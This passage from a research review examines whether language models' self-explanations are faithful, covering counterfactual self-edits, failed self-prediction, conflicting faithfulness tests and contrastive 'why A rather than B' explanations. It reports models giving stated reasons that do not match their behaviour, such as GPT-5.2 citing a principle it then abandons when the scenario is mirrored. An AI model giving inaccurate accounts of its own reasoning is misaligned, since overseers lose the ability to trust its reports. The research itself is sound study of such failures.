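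Asking for the smallest possible edit caused the opposite problem. On the income task, the share of edits that changed the prediction fell from an average of 97% to 36% across the seven models. Over all three tasks, the models found the smallest successful edit only 15% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task, so randomness in its predictions does not explain the failures.

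In 30 reasoning traces from one model, Mayne and colleagues found no case where the model explicitly tried to predict its own response. It often reasoned as if some other model would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own behaviour step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models edit film reviews and e-SNLI pairs. Each doubling in model size raised the share of edits that changed the model's own label by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also more often edited words that people had highlighted.

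The researchers then asked the models to identify the main reasons for a label before editing the text. This made the explanations more plausible, since the edits were smaller and closer to people's highlights, but also less faithful, since fewer edits changed the label.

More recent models also misjudge their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives a selected example of this failure, in which a short misleading statement was added to a mathematics problem. The addition changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same. Across a larger set of tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than a simple baseline but far from perfectly. Reinforcement learning improved their predictions, but it is unclear whether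 it did so by giving them better access to their own processes.

### Disagreement between explanations and between tests

If a model gives two kinds of explanation for the same decision, they should be compatible. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared two kinds as models decided whether two records describe the same thing. The models rated the importance of each feature and proposed edits that would change the decision. ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama 3.1 often proposed edits to features they had not rated as important. Claude 4.6 was more consistent, but two explanations can be consistent and still be wrong.

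Tests of faithfulness can also disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to explanations from four models on six datasets. One combines three checks, including whether a model's prediction changes when the explanation is rewritten to support another label. The other puts a similarly altered explanation in the prompt and checks whether the model follows it. The two tests gave opposite results for about half of the explanations.

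Some of that disagreement arises because the researchers counted only the top-scoring quarter as faithful on the first test. A more basic problem is that the models had originally answered these questions wrongly, and Dhaini and colleagues had them write new explanations for the correct answers. Each model was therefore explaining a label it had not chosen, so its explanation could not show why it had made its original choice.

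The study's main question was which explanations are most useful as examples in a prompt. On e-SNLI, average accuracy was 72.4% with examples that had no explanations, 72.6% with human explanations and 71.1% with the models' own. On ECQA, accuracy was highest with explanations from GPT-4o mini, at 79.9%, compared with 77.3% for human explanations and 75.3% for the models' own. Choosing the models' most faithful explanations raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average across the six datasets. An explanation's usefulness as an example is therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness.

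### Evidence that models' explanations are informative

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

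(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% provides a quarter of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. An observer who always knew one model's most likely answer would have scored 78%, while that model's explanations scored 36%.

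To test whether any sensible explanation would help an observer as much, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models.

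That difference is the study's evidence for self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information another model could supply. An explanation of why an answer is reasonable can help predict a model's behaviour because models often choose reasonable answers for ordinary reasons.

It is still disputed whether the rest comes from self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, notes that when building a system to explain a model's internal activity, that model is usually a better starting point than other models. It also reports a study in which models were no better at predicting the randomness setting used for their own outputs than the one used for other models' outputs.

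Average gains can also hide serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Its principle was a reasonable justification for the first choice, but the model didn't follow it in the second.

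### Truer, or only easier to test?

A stated reason is easier to test when it names a foil. Atanasova and colleagues had to search for words that would change a label, but when a model rejects a film for lacking a date of death, a researcher already knows what text to add. The researcher can check whether the profile lacks a date of death, then add one and see whether the model's choice changes.

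The first of these checks exposes many false reasons. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, Rastogi found that the models contrasted their choice with a rejected option in 20.8% of cases unprompted and in 72.5% when asked to. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained what the model had described as missing. Asking for a contrast did not make the complaints more accurate, since 31.6% were false in unprompted contrasts and 31.8% in requested ones.

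Besch and Gerstenberg report that asking models for contrasts can also bring their explanations closer to what people prefer, but this does not show that the explanations become more faithful. The self-generated edits are a further reason for doubt, because the models were given the foil and still often failed to identify the edit that would produce it.

None of these experiments directly compares the faithfulness of plain and contrastive explanations of the same choices. To do that, researchers could sometimes ask a model "Why A?" and sometimes "Why A rather than B?", then change the fact each answer cites. If the model's choice depended on the cited fact more often after the second question, naming the foil would have made the stated reasons more faithful. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that naming the foil makes stated reasons easier to test.
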